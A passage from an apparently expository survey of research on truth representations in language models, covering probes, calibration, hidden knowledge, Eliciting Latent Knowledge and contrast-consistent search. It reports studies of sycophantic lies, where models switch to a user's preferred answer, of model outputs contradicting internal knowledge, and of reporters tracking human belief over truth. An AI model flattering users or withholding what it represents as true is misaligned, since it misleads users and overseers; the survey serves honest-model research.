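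This makes the negation failure look less serious than it did in 2023, but doesn't fully explain it. Levinstein and Herrmann read the last few layers of their model, where "not" should already have had its effect. Their more flexible probes may have learned peculiarities of the training topics, or some of their statements may have been confusing, as Marks and Tegmark thought. Nobody has rerun the original test in a way that would show which explanation is right.

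### Claims that take several steps to check

Poulis and colleagues also varied how much work it takes to check a claim. The simplest claims placed one city in one country. The hardest claims about cities required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. A separate series used sums with one, two or three operations.

Probes transferred well between the simplest tasks. At layer 25, a probe fitted to equations such as 37 + 15 = 52 had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest kinds of statement about cities. When the prompt first asked whether the statement was correct, the average rose to 1.0. These equations and city statements share no obvious surface feature.

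Probes did much worse on harder claims. A probe fitted to counting among two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on counting among five, even though the model could look up every city involved. A probe fitted to sums with two operations stayed below 0.65 on sums with three. The readings became available in early or middle layers for simple facts, but only in much later layers for sums and for counting longer lists.

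One explanation is that the model hadn't worked out the answer. It had to do so while reading the statement, without writing down any steps, and Poulis and colleagues didn't test whether it could. If it couldn't, the probe should give a weak reading, since there would be no judgement to find. But this doesn't explain everything, because a probe fitted directly to counting among five cities had an AUROC of 0.82. The activations therefore contained a good deal of information about the answer, which the direction that worked for simple claims didn't pick up. The harder statements were also longer, which may account for some of the difference.

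By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, probes can read different claims at different layers without violating uniformity, as long as researchers can predict which layer to use. Needing a new direction for each level of difficulty would be a more serious problem. If training a model to predict text rewards tracking truth, these results suggest it does so mainly for claims the model can check by recalling a fact or doing a single calculation.

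### Claims that are neither true nor false

Datasets of true and false statements leave out sentences that are neither. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, designed a probe with a third category for such sentences. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, then applied this probe to sixteen base and post-trained models.

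Dies and colleagues first fitted a probe to separate true statements from everything else. Some of their sentences used invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". Others were claims from well-known fiction, such as that Bikini Bottom, the home of SpongeBob SquarePants, is in the Pacific Ocean. They then relabelled either the invented or the fictional sentences as true, fitted the probe again, and counted how many of its classifications changed.

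Relabelling the invented sentences changed about 5% of classifications for statements about cities, 12.2% for medical treatments and 40.6% for word meanings. Most of the changes for word meanings involved true statements that the new probe no longer classified as true. Relabelling the fictional sentences changed less than 10% of classifications in every domain. Dies and colleagues conclude that the stability of a truth direction depends on how familiar the model is with the content.

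The 40.6% partly reflects the sizes of the datasets. There were 3,500 invented sentences about the meanings of words and only 2,469 true ones, so the second probe mostly had to learn to label invented sentences as true. But dataset size can't be the whole explanation, because that domain had almost as many fictional sentences as true ones, and the fictional sentences had a much smaller effect.

The activations explain this result: for statements about cities, the average distance from the true statements was 0.40 for false ones, 0.58 for invented ones and 2.28 for fictional ones. Models therefore seem to separate fiction from fact much more sharply than true from false, although the unusual spellings of fictional names could account for part of that distance. Invented claims have activations much like those of ordinary factual claims, so little separates them from a boundary between true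 and false.

Base and post-trained models differed only slightly. When the definition of truth changed, probes on base models more often stopped classifying some statements as true, while probes on post-trained models more often started classifying additional statements as true.

### When the model is mistaken

A probe that reads a model's own judgement should be wrong when the model is wrong. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested this on three post-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by checking whether the models take back false answers.

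A model asked to name a politician born in New York City may answer "Hillary Clinton", but correctly answer "Chicago" when asked separately where she was born. Yang and Jia collected wrong answers that the models had the information to reject, as shown by their replies to follow-up questions. When Yang and Jia let the models continue writing after these answers, the models took back at most about a quarter of them.

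Yang and Jia fitted linear probes to right and wrong answers from three collections of general-knowledge questions unrelated to taking answers back. On the new questions, the probes were poor at predicting whether the models' answers were correct, but much better at predicting which answers the models would take back. If the probe scored a false answer as correct, the model usually did not take it back.

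Steering gave stronger evidence. Yang and Jia took a direction from the right and wrong general-knowledge answers and steered the models along it at the last token of each new answer. Steering towards "wrong" made the models take back more than 70% of answers, including correct ones, while steering towards "right" reduced the rate almost to zero. Few studies come closer to the standard of use, because the direction came from different questions and affected something the models did without being asked to judge truth.

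The results are less encouraging on coherence. The models could say where Clinton was born, yet the probe classified her as a correct answer even though her birthplace made that answer wrong. Yang and Jia call what the probe reads a "momentary" belief. It could also be a looser association between the answer and the question, since Clinton represented New York in the Senate. Either way, the direction doesn't simply record the facts the model has stored. Base models may behave differently, because post-training can encourage or discourage admitting a mistake to a user.

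### Five kinds of truth

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tried to explain why some probes transfer well and others fail. Ying and colleagues wrote or adapted statements covering five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. For example, "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counts as a fictional truth, and "I told the jury the correct information" counts as an ethical one because it describes good behaviour.

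Their main model was the post-trained Llama 3.3 70B. Probes fitted to each kind of statement had an AUROC above 0.95 on further examples of the same kind, and transferred well to the other four kinds. Earlier work had not found uniformity this broad, and it makes truth in the ordinary sense a less convincing description of what the probes read. Frodo is fictional, so a statement that he carried something is not literally true, and a description of telling a jury the correct information is true only if someone did it. All five kinds seem to share something closer to "acceptable by the standard that applies here".

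Ying and colleagues then tested two kinds of statement that they count as lies. For sycophantic lies, they asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics and recorded its answers. They then repeated the questions with a short biography of the user, who claimed relevant expertise and stated a preferred answer. If the model switched to that answer, they counted it as a lie. The matching honest cases used the same question and biography but a different preferred answer, and the model kept its original answer.

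In the other test, the prompt asked the model to "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Because the user wanted false statements, Ying and colleagues counted the true ones as lies. A probe that read plain truth would score close to 0, while one that read whether the speaker was doing as asked would score close to 1.

Probes fitted to the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these two tests, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. On the second test, they therefore followed neither plain truth nor the user's expectation. This fits the earlier evidence that context can disturb a probe's readings. A probe fitted to the pretend-dishonest statements had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of truth, so it had partly learned to score falsehoods as acceptable.

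The near-chance result for sycophantic lies is harder to interpret. Ying and colleagues assume that the model's first answer is what it takes to be true. But a user who claims to have a doctorate in mathematics and to believe the answer is A has provided some evidence for A. If this persuades the model, its new answer isn't a lie, and a probe that scores it as true is right. The result could therefore include cases where the model changed its mind as well as lies that the probe missed.

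### One direction or a sum of several

When Ying and colleagues fitted a probe to all their datasets at once, it worked well on all of them, including both kinds of lie. They take this to mean that a general truth direction exists and that probes fitted to a single kind of statement fail to find it.

That conclusion needs care, because a direction can separate true from false on every kind of statement without corresponding to anything general in the model. Suppose facts separate along one direction and sycophantic answers along a perpendicular one, and neither kind of statement varies along the other's direction. The sum of the two directions then separates both kinds, even though the model computed them independently. Llama 3.3 70B's activations have 8,192 dimensions, which gives a probe many directions to combine in this way.

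Ying and colleagues also tested how much the kinds of truth have in common. They found a direction that classified statements well across all the datasets, removed it from the activations, and fitted another. The first direction had accuracies between 85% and 100%, and the next few also worked well on all the datasets. After removing several of these, they could still find directions that classified one kind of statement accurately but did no better than chance on the others. When they removed everything that linearly predicted one kind of truth, probes for the other kinds still classified their own statements perfectly but transferred less well.

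They conclude that truth directions form a spectrum from general to specific, and that most of the shared ones cover only some kinds of statement. This explains why research groups have reached opposite conclusions, since one group can find a probe that transfers widely in the same model where another finds one that doesn't.

They also showed that the angle between two probes' weights is an unreliable way to compare truth directions, though researchers often treat perpendicular probes as evidence of separate notions of truth. Activations vary substantially in fewer than 100 of the model's 8,192 dimensions, so differences between probes in the remaining dimensions barely affect their scores. Ordinary cosine similarity, which counts every dimension equally, explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred. A version that gave more weight to the dimensions where activations vary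 explained 98%. Poulis and colleagues had found that asking a model to judge a statement made its truth direction almost perpendicular to the original one. That angle alone is weak evidence of a different representation, though their probes also lost accuracy when transferred between the two prompts.

The general direction did poorly when used to steer the model, as the earlier steering results suggest. On 1,024 factual questions put to the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, steering with specific directions raised the odds of the correct answer over a similar wrong one by about 5% on average, while steering with the general direction lowered them by about 7%. Both effects were largest when the model was already confident, and steering rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one.

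Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect what the model writes. If so, the general direction could still be useful for monitoring, but it wouldn't be a belief in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense. The test was somewhat unfair, however, because the general direction also had to fit sycophantic answers. These have little to do with factual recall, and steering along the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm.

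### Before and after post-training

Ying and colleagues repeated the test on base models to see where the gap between facts and sycophancy came from. Probes fitted to other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both the 70-billion and the 8-billion-parameter Llama models, compared with 0.62 in the 70-billion chat version and 0.59 in the 8-billion one. A smaller Llama model and two Qwen models showed the same pattern.

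This is the most direct evidence in these studies that post-training changes how a model represents truth. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models flatter users more than base models do, but the comparison doesn't show that the change in activations causes the flattery. Post-training might also teach models to treat a user's stated expertise as better evidence, in which case more of the supposed lies would reflect a change in what the model represents as true.

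The base model's activations connect flattery with falsehood more closely than the chat model's do, though not closely enough for reliable detection. This mildly supports the idea that models acquire a notion of truth before they are trained on human ratings.

### What would separate truth from common opinion

A record of common opinion could pass nearly every test described so far. It would be accurate on settled questions, it would reverse when a statement was negated, and it would work equally well for cities and for Spanish words. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards can separate a belief from an association between words, but they can't show whether the belief tracks truth or common opinion.

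A probe on a base model would settle the question if it scored popular myths as false even where most of the training text asserts them. Researchers would fit the probe to uncontroversial statements, half of them negated, and then test it on statements such as "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" and its denial. They would need a model with published training text to count how often people assert the myth and how often they reject it. Merullo and colleagues have already done similar counts for countries and their capitals. The prompt would have to be neutral, because mentioning other myths might suggest to the model that the writer is sceptical.

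If the probe tracks truth, a myth should score low no matter how often the text repeats it. If the probe tracks what people write, scores should rise and fall with how often the text repeats the claim. If it tracks the speaker, scores should change with the apparent writer.

A low score for the myth would be more informative than a high one, since the model might score the myth as true only because it never learned the evidence against it. Researchers would therefore have to choose myths for which they can show that the model has learned this evidence, for example by testing whether it correctly completes a summary of the X-ray studies on knuckle cracking. None of these probe studies could make this comparison, because none sorted its statements by how often the training text asserts them.

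## Whether a base model knows more than it says and more than people write

A probe could classify the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis as false even while the model keeps writing that it is true. The model would then represent a truth that its output contradicts. It is harder to find out whether a model can also represent truths that people have not written down, because its training text doesn't contain the correct answers.

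### Why prediction produces calibrated guesses

A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often it is right, so that claims it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. Training a base model to predict text pushes it towards calibration, because its average loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show why training should close the gap between the total probability a model gives to all texts whose probability is above some threshold and how often those texts occur. If we scale the probabilities of these texts up or down together, the loss changes at a rate equal to the gap, so as long as there is a gap, a small rescaling would lower the loss.

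Pretraining makes a model's probabilities match the text, so they match the facts only where the text is right. A predictor perfectly calibrated to the text can therefore still favour the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known early test in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They gave base models with up to 52 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The largest models were well calibrated. Calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt, but got worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. Kadavath and colleagues also had the models propose answers to open questions and then judge whether each answer was true. These judgements were also well calibrated when the prompt included examples.

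"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" describes the standard for these judgements as "accepted truth in the wider world (i.e. according to humans)", so most of its results can't separate truth from common opinion. TruthfulQA is a partial exception, since many of its questions have popular wrong answers, and the largest models were well calibrated on it too. But the models saw the answer options before responding, and TruthfulQA's options give clues to the correct answer.

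Later work mostly confirms that base models are calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured confidence in the meaning of an answer instead of its exact wording, using models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and size made little difference. On mathematics problems, they were no longer well calibrated when they wrote out their reasoning before answering.

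Post-training often damages calibration. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that instruction tuning made open models overconfident on a standard test of knowledge, regardless of the instruction dataset. The damage may be partly superficial. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human preferences looked miscalibrated, but that a single adjustment making all their probabilities less extreme corrected most of the miscalibration on several tests. For this to work, the models must still have been more confident in the answers that were more likely to be right.

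### Why a calibrated model must write falsehoods

A base model can be well calibrated and still write many false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that it has to, even if its training text contains no errors. They compare writing true statements with a simpler task, in which the model has to classify statements as valid or not. Half the statements in this task come from the training distribution, and the other half are false statements picked at random. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. The result is

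err ≥ 2 · err_class − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is false, err_class is its error rate on the classification task, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is the calibration gap at that threshold.

If the training text never mentions a person, the model has no information about which of 365 dates is their birthday. One date is true and 364 are false. A calibrated model therefore gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as false, including the right one. It gets half of the classification task wrong, and δ is zero. By the formula, at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, of its answers will be false. The actual share is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

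Applying this to a whole body of text requires knowing how often the model will face a fact it has never seen. Alan Turing found that this can be estimated by counting the items that appear exactly once. Suppose the text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday it gives only once. Then about 20% of further statements would concern people whose birthday it has not given. Kalai and colleagues' theorem subtracts allowances for chance and guarantees that a calibrated model gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved an earlier form of this result, without prompts or the option of answering "I don't know", in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

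The theorem applies to models that predict text well, so it doesn't cover a program that answers "I don't know" to everything, which would never write a falsehood but would predict text very badly. The theorem also means that false answers are weak evidence against an internal notion of truth. If a model writes "15 June" after giving that date a probability of 1/365, the probability reflects that the date is a guess, but a reader who sees only the date can't tell.

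### Doubt that never reaches the page

In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small base model trained only on classical Chinese would write "I don't know" when its probabilities were spread across many possible continuations. They compared its perplexity, which is higher for text the model gives lower probability, on 92 real historical events and 92 invented ones. An invented campaign by a real general had 2.4 times the perplexity of real history on average. Adding a fictional detail to a real event, such as the poet Su Shi presenting the art of flying after passing his examination, made its perplexity 4.2 times as high.

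But the model used expressions of doubt in 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar questions, compared with 8.3% for familiar ones. In its training text, officials often say "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed answer. The model had learned the phrase as a courtesy that goes with questions it can answer. The difference between the two rates is only suggestive, because it comes from successive copies of a single model. Still, none of the eight models that Chen and colleagues tested, in three languages, expressed doubt when it lacked knowledge.

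It is less clear that the model's surprise reflects knowledge of history. The model may have found real events less surprising partly because it had seen some of the wording before. One real event in the test contains a phrase that appears 40 times in the training text, while the phrase for the invented campaign never appears.

### When probes and answers disagree

Several researchers have interpreted gaps between a model's answers and probes of its internal states as a kind of lying. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined these gaps in two early base models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, by fitting linear probes to questions with right and wrong answers and comparing the probes with the models' own answers. The accuracies for GPT-J were as follows:

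| Type of question | Model's own answer | Probe | Weighted average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| General yes-or-no questions | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| School science | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| True and false claims about well-known things | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Liu and colleagues divide the disagreements into three kinds. In confabulation, the model gives a wrong answer confidently while the probe is unsure. In "deception", which they put in quotation marks because they make no claim about intent, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. In heterogeneity, the model and the probe do better on different questions.

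Most disagreements were of the first or third kind. The probes often did better because they were better calibrated on uncertain questions. Confident contradictions were rare on two of the three sets. They were more common on the claims in the last row, but the probes also made many mistakes on those claims. The model's own answers to them were no better than guessing, which suggests that the prompt did not convey the task. Liu and colleagues thought a better prompt could change that result.

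The comparison also favours the probe, because it learns from labelled examples and the model gets none. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of examples, its answers became more accurate than the probe's on two of the three sets. So part of the gap comes from what the probe learned about the task. But combining the probe with the model's answers improved accuracy on science questions, which shows that each had information the other lacked.

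### Answers a model ranks first but never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define hidden knowledge using all the plausible answers to a question rather than a single one. They pair each correct answer with each incorrect one and count how often a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. A model has hidden knowledge if a method that uses its activations ranks the correct answer higher more often than every method that uses only its output probabilities.

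They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if the model had not produced it. They compared a linear probe with three scores based on output probabilities. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

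| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |

Gemma 2 9B nearly always answered "BMW" and never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked both correct answers above every wrong one. Across all questions, the probe's rankings were on average 40% better than the best output-based ones. For 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced a correct answer.

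Gekhman and colleagues call this perfect knowledge, but it means only that the probe ranked right answers above wrong ones. The probe gave the right answer, "Volvo Buses", a score of 0.465, so it leaned towards calling it wrong. The size of the gap also depends on how the model is questioned. It was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama 3, because asking Llama whether an answer was true recovered much of what its ordinary answers missed. The probe had learned from labelled examples, as in Liu and colleagues' tests.

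All three models had also been through post-training, which tends to concentrate probability on a few answers. A base model might write "Volvo Buses" more often, which would narrow the gap. Together, these studies make it likely that base models hold some factual information that their answers don't show. But that information comes from what people have written, since a public database lists who made the bus.

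### Two reporters that fit the same data

Knowledge that people lack is harder to get at. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, illustrates the difficulty with an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security cameras will show. A thief might take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of a camera. The system would need to represent the theft to predict what happens next, but a person watching the video would see nothing wrong.

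The owners therefore train a second component, called a reporter, to read the system's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where they know the answer. A reporter could fit all these cases either by looking up whether the diamond is there according to the system or by working out what a person watching the video would believe. As with the engineer's labels for computer code, the two methods give different answers only when the person is mistaken.

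A linear probe is a very simple reporter and has the same problem. Christiano and colleagues worried that training might favour the second reporter because it could be simpler. This is a particular concern for language models because people wrote their training text. A good predictor of that text already needs some representation of what people believe, and a probe could pick that up.

### Burns's case for a separate truth feature

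Burns expected much stronger models to represent both what people believe and what is true. He imagined a model trained to predict news articles from their publication dates, or the results of actions from descriptions of them. Writers don't determine the results of the elections and experiments they report, so a model that predicts those results well needs a picture of the world that could become more accurate than the writers' own. A base model can already guess an author's gender better than people can, a skill that helps it predict text but that writers don't need.

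He also expected a model to consistently represent only a few features that resemble truth. It might be useful for the model to track whether a claim is true and whether people would think so, but rarely to work out what Bill Gates in particular would think. If there were only two such features, one for truth and one for human opinion, researchers could distinguish them by using questions too hard for any person, on which only the truth feature should be confident.

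Burns's own two objections still apply. A model might not connect its knowledge to sentences, and a search for truth might find human opinion instead.

The first objection is the stronger one. A second feature lowers the loss only where truth and common opinion differ and the text follows the truth, as when an experiment contradicts what researchers expected. Most web text isn't like that. Burns's test for telling the features apart works where people are undecided, but it fails on popular myths, where the feature for human opinion would be confident and wrong.

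### Truths that follow from the text

A model might infer some unwritten facts from what people have written, because those facts follow patterns. No predictor can infer an unwritten fact like a particular person's birthday, however much other text it has.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that Kalai and Vempala's theorem leaves out this second kind. The theorem assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and since nearly all are false, a model has almost no chance of writing a new truth. Uzunoglu and colleagues add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the evidence makes plausible but doesn't settle. If a model's statements from the frontier have a 20% chance of being true on average, it will write four new falsehoods for every new truth, and at 50% it will write equal numbers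 of each.

They then fine-tuned two models to propose chemical formulas that fit a description of a crystal and its desired properties. The models recovered some formulas that entered a public database only after their pretraining data ended. The models recovered more of these when more of the fine-tuning examples came from combinations of elements that appeared only once. So a language model can write down truths that were not in its pretraining text. But both models had already been post-trained, and the test measured what they wrote, not whether their activations separated the right formulas from the wrong ones.

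More capable systems have gone much further. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim in algebra, that was found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes a result in particle physics. Physicists had long assumed that one class of interactions between gluons, the particles that bind quarks together, had an amplitude of zero in the simplest approximation. GPT-5.2 conjectured a formula for a nonzero amplitude under some conditions, and an internal OpenAI model proved it.

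AI systems can therefore reach truths that contradict what experts have written. But developers train these systems heavily after pretraining, often by rewarding correct answers rather than text prediction. The systems also reason at length and can check each step. A system can discover that a statement is true by proving it, even if nothing in its activations marked the statement as true before the proof.

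### Models whose text stops in 1930

A cleaner test would take a base model trained only on text written before some past date and ask it about things people found out later. Researchers have recently built several such models. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

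Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found a similar rise in surprisal in a model whose text ends in 1913, while a modern Llama model's surprisal was about the same for events from every period. The Llama model serves as a control, which *Lüshi-1840* (2026) notes, in discussing earlier work, that researchers need to interpret such a rise.

These results show that the models mostly lack later knowledge. They give little evidence about whether a model can infer truths its writers missed, because no text from 1930 settles who will win an election in 1948. Levine and colleagues propose a more relevant test, whether a model can arrive at later inventions and discoveries such as the helicopter or Turing's theory of computation, but they don't report results for it. They did find that their models could write very simple Python programs after seeing examples. Given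 a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward, one model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus, which is a small but real step beyond anything in its training text.

Michael Hla's GPT-1900 project aims more directly at discovery in physics. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the full procedure adds fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for discovery, so a success would not show what pretraining alone produced. The standard version was also trained on some text from after 1900. Leaks of later text are a general problem. Talkie, for example, learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany from later text that got past its filter.

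### A test with continental drift

The decisive experiment would be to look for truth in a base model's activations on questions that the writers it learned from got wrong. Continental drift is a good example. By 1930, geologists knew that matching fossils and rocks lay on both sides of the South Atlantic. Alfred Wegener had argued that Africa and South America were once joined and had drifted apart. Most geologists rejected this, and many believed instead that a land bridge had connected the continents and later sunk. Wegener was right about the drift, though he was wrong about what caused it.

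Researchers could fit a probe to statements that nobody disputed in 1930 and compare its scores for continental drift and the land bridge. The probe would favour the land bridge if it tracked opinion and drift if it tracked truth. It could get one pair right by luck, so they would need many pairs, each with a rejected claim that later proved true and an accepted one that proved false. They would also need to include rejected claims that stayed rejected, to check whether the probe merely favoured unusual ideas.

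Later accounts of a discovery could have leaked into the training text and produced the right result for the wrong reason, so the researchers would have to search for them. They should also record which claim the model gives a higher probability. If it wrote that the continents had drifted, it would know more than most of the people who wrote its training text, but not more than it said. If it wrote about land bridges while the probe favoured drift, it would know more than it said and more than most people had written.

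A negative result would be hard to interpret with present models of this kind. A model that can write only one-line programs may not be able to weigh geological evidence, and it can't represent a conclusion it is unable to draw. The researchers could check this by putting the evidence about fossils and rocks in the prompt and seeing whether the model then favours continental drift. If it does, but the probe still indicates the land bridge when the evidence isn't in the prompt, the model probably can reach the truth but hasn't used that ability to form its own judgement.

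## Whether truth can be picked out without labels

Even the test with continental drift would start from labelled statements, the ones nobody disputed in 1930. People can label statements only when they know the answer, and they sometimes get those labels wrong. If pretraining leaves a distinct notion of truth in a model, researchers might be able to find it without labels, by looking for something in the model that behaves as truth should. Getting a model's own judgement of truth this way is called unsupervised elicitation.

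### Contrast pairs and a two-part loss

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method whose success Burns's wider argument was meant to explain. CCS answers each of a set of yes-or-no questions both ways, which gives contrast pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One text in each pair is true and the other false, but nobody records which.

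The two texts also end in different words, which may affect the activations much more than the difference in truth does. CCS removes this effect by normalization, which subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. Suppose one of the numbers in a model's activations is 6 for "Are cats mammals? Yes" and −6 for the "No" version, while for "Are cats reptiles?" it is 4 and −4. Before normalization, the number mostly depends on whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No". The averages are 5 and −5, and subtracting them leaves 1 and −1 for the question about mammals, and −1 and 1 for the one about reptiles. The number is now positive for the true text in each pair.

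CCS then fits a linear probe that turns normalized activations into a probability that the text is true. With no labels to fit, it chooses the weights that minimise a loss with two parts:

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first part penalizes inconsistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. A probe could avoid this penalty by always outputting 0.5, so the second part penalizes lack of confidence.

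| p(yes) | p(no) | Inconsistency | Lack of confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 0.12 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

A probe that doubles the normalized number and converts it to a probability with the logistic function would produce the first row for mammals and the second for reptiles. Its answer to each question is the average of p(yes) and 1 − p(no), so it gives "yes" a probability of 88% for mammals and 12% for reptiles. Without normalization, the same probe would answer "yes" to both questions with a loss of almost zero.

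The first two rows have the same loss, so a probe that gets every answer backwards does as well as one that gets them all right. Burns and colleagues scored the probe by whichever reading was more accurate, which required the true answers for that one choice. They suggested that the model's treatment of "and" could settle the choice instead. If two statements fall into opposite groups, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement. The group that the joined statement falls into must then be the false one.

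### What CCS found

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions, covering subjects such as the sentiment of film reviews, the topics of news articles and common sense. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on nine of the ten sets. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe fitted with labels. The accuracy of CCS also varied with the wording of the prompt about half as much as that of the models' own answers.

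Another test put a list of absurd answers before each question, such as the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the model still represented correct answers when it gave wrong ones. However, a list of correct answers had a similar effect, so the extra text may only have disrupted the model's answers.

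Most of these models had further training, for example on answering questions or judging whether one sentence follows from another. The results were weaker for GPT-J, a base model without this training. CCS scored 61.7%, compared with 56.0% for the model's own answers and 78.1% for the linear probe trained with labels. CCS therefore achieved about 12 of the probe's 28 points above guessing without using labels.

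Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They took the difference between the model's normalized activations for the two texts in each pair, then found the top principal component, the direction along which these differences vary most. This method scored 70.1%, almost as much as CCS. They concluded that truth is often a salient feature of a model's activations. But the simpler method doesn't use logical consistency, which was supposed to identify truth.

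### Why any feature can pass the test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that consistency can't identify truth. A probe could track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, by giving the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities would always add up to 1 and one of them would always be 0, so the loss would be zero.

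Their second theorem covers probes that give probabilities between 0 and 1. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to the "Yes" text and 0.2 to the "No" text. Changing these to 0.1 and 0.8 reverses the answer but leaves the loss unchanged if the confidence penalty treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike, as it does in a corrected version of CCS. Any probe can therefore be changed to give any chosen set of answers, with the same loss, by reversing its answers to selected questions.

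The theorems mean that a low loss is no evidence of knowledge, and that what CCS finds depends on which features are easiest to read. They don't show that CCS will find a probe that counts letters, because a linear probe may be unable to do so and training may never arrive at the necessary weights.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, traced this to the confidence penalty by removing each part of the loss in turn. On Amazon reviews, using the base model Llama 2 7B, the full loss gave 93% accuracy, the confidence penalty alone gave 94%, and the consistency penalty alone gave 67%. A probe can be consistent just by reading a direction along which activations hardly vary, since both probabilities then stay near 0.5. The confidence penalty pushes the probe towards directions along which activations vary a lot, and so towards whatever is salient.

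Schouten and Bloem therefore propose measuring consistency relative to how much the activations vary along a direction. This lets them calculate the best direction exactly instead of searching from random starting weights, which had made the accuracy of CCS vary widely between runs on some sets of questions. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the standard deviation between runs was up to 14 points.

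### Bananas, sheds and Alice

To see what CCS finds in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to prompts for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. When they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, the unsupervised methods did no better than chance on the reviews. The top principal component and many of the CCS probes instead sorted the prompts by their last word, and some of the probes did so perfectly.

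They then replaced the random words with an opinion, adding "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The methods now predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. This doesn't show that models represent what speakers believe, because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, the probes may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

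A third experiment avoided that problem by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. In the prompt, Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic when a text is about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while staying accurate on other topics. The principal component mostly still gave the right answers. With a smaller instruction-tuned model, the methods followed Alice's opinion only after she repeated it several times, so post-training may make correct answers stand out more.

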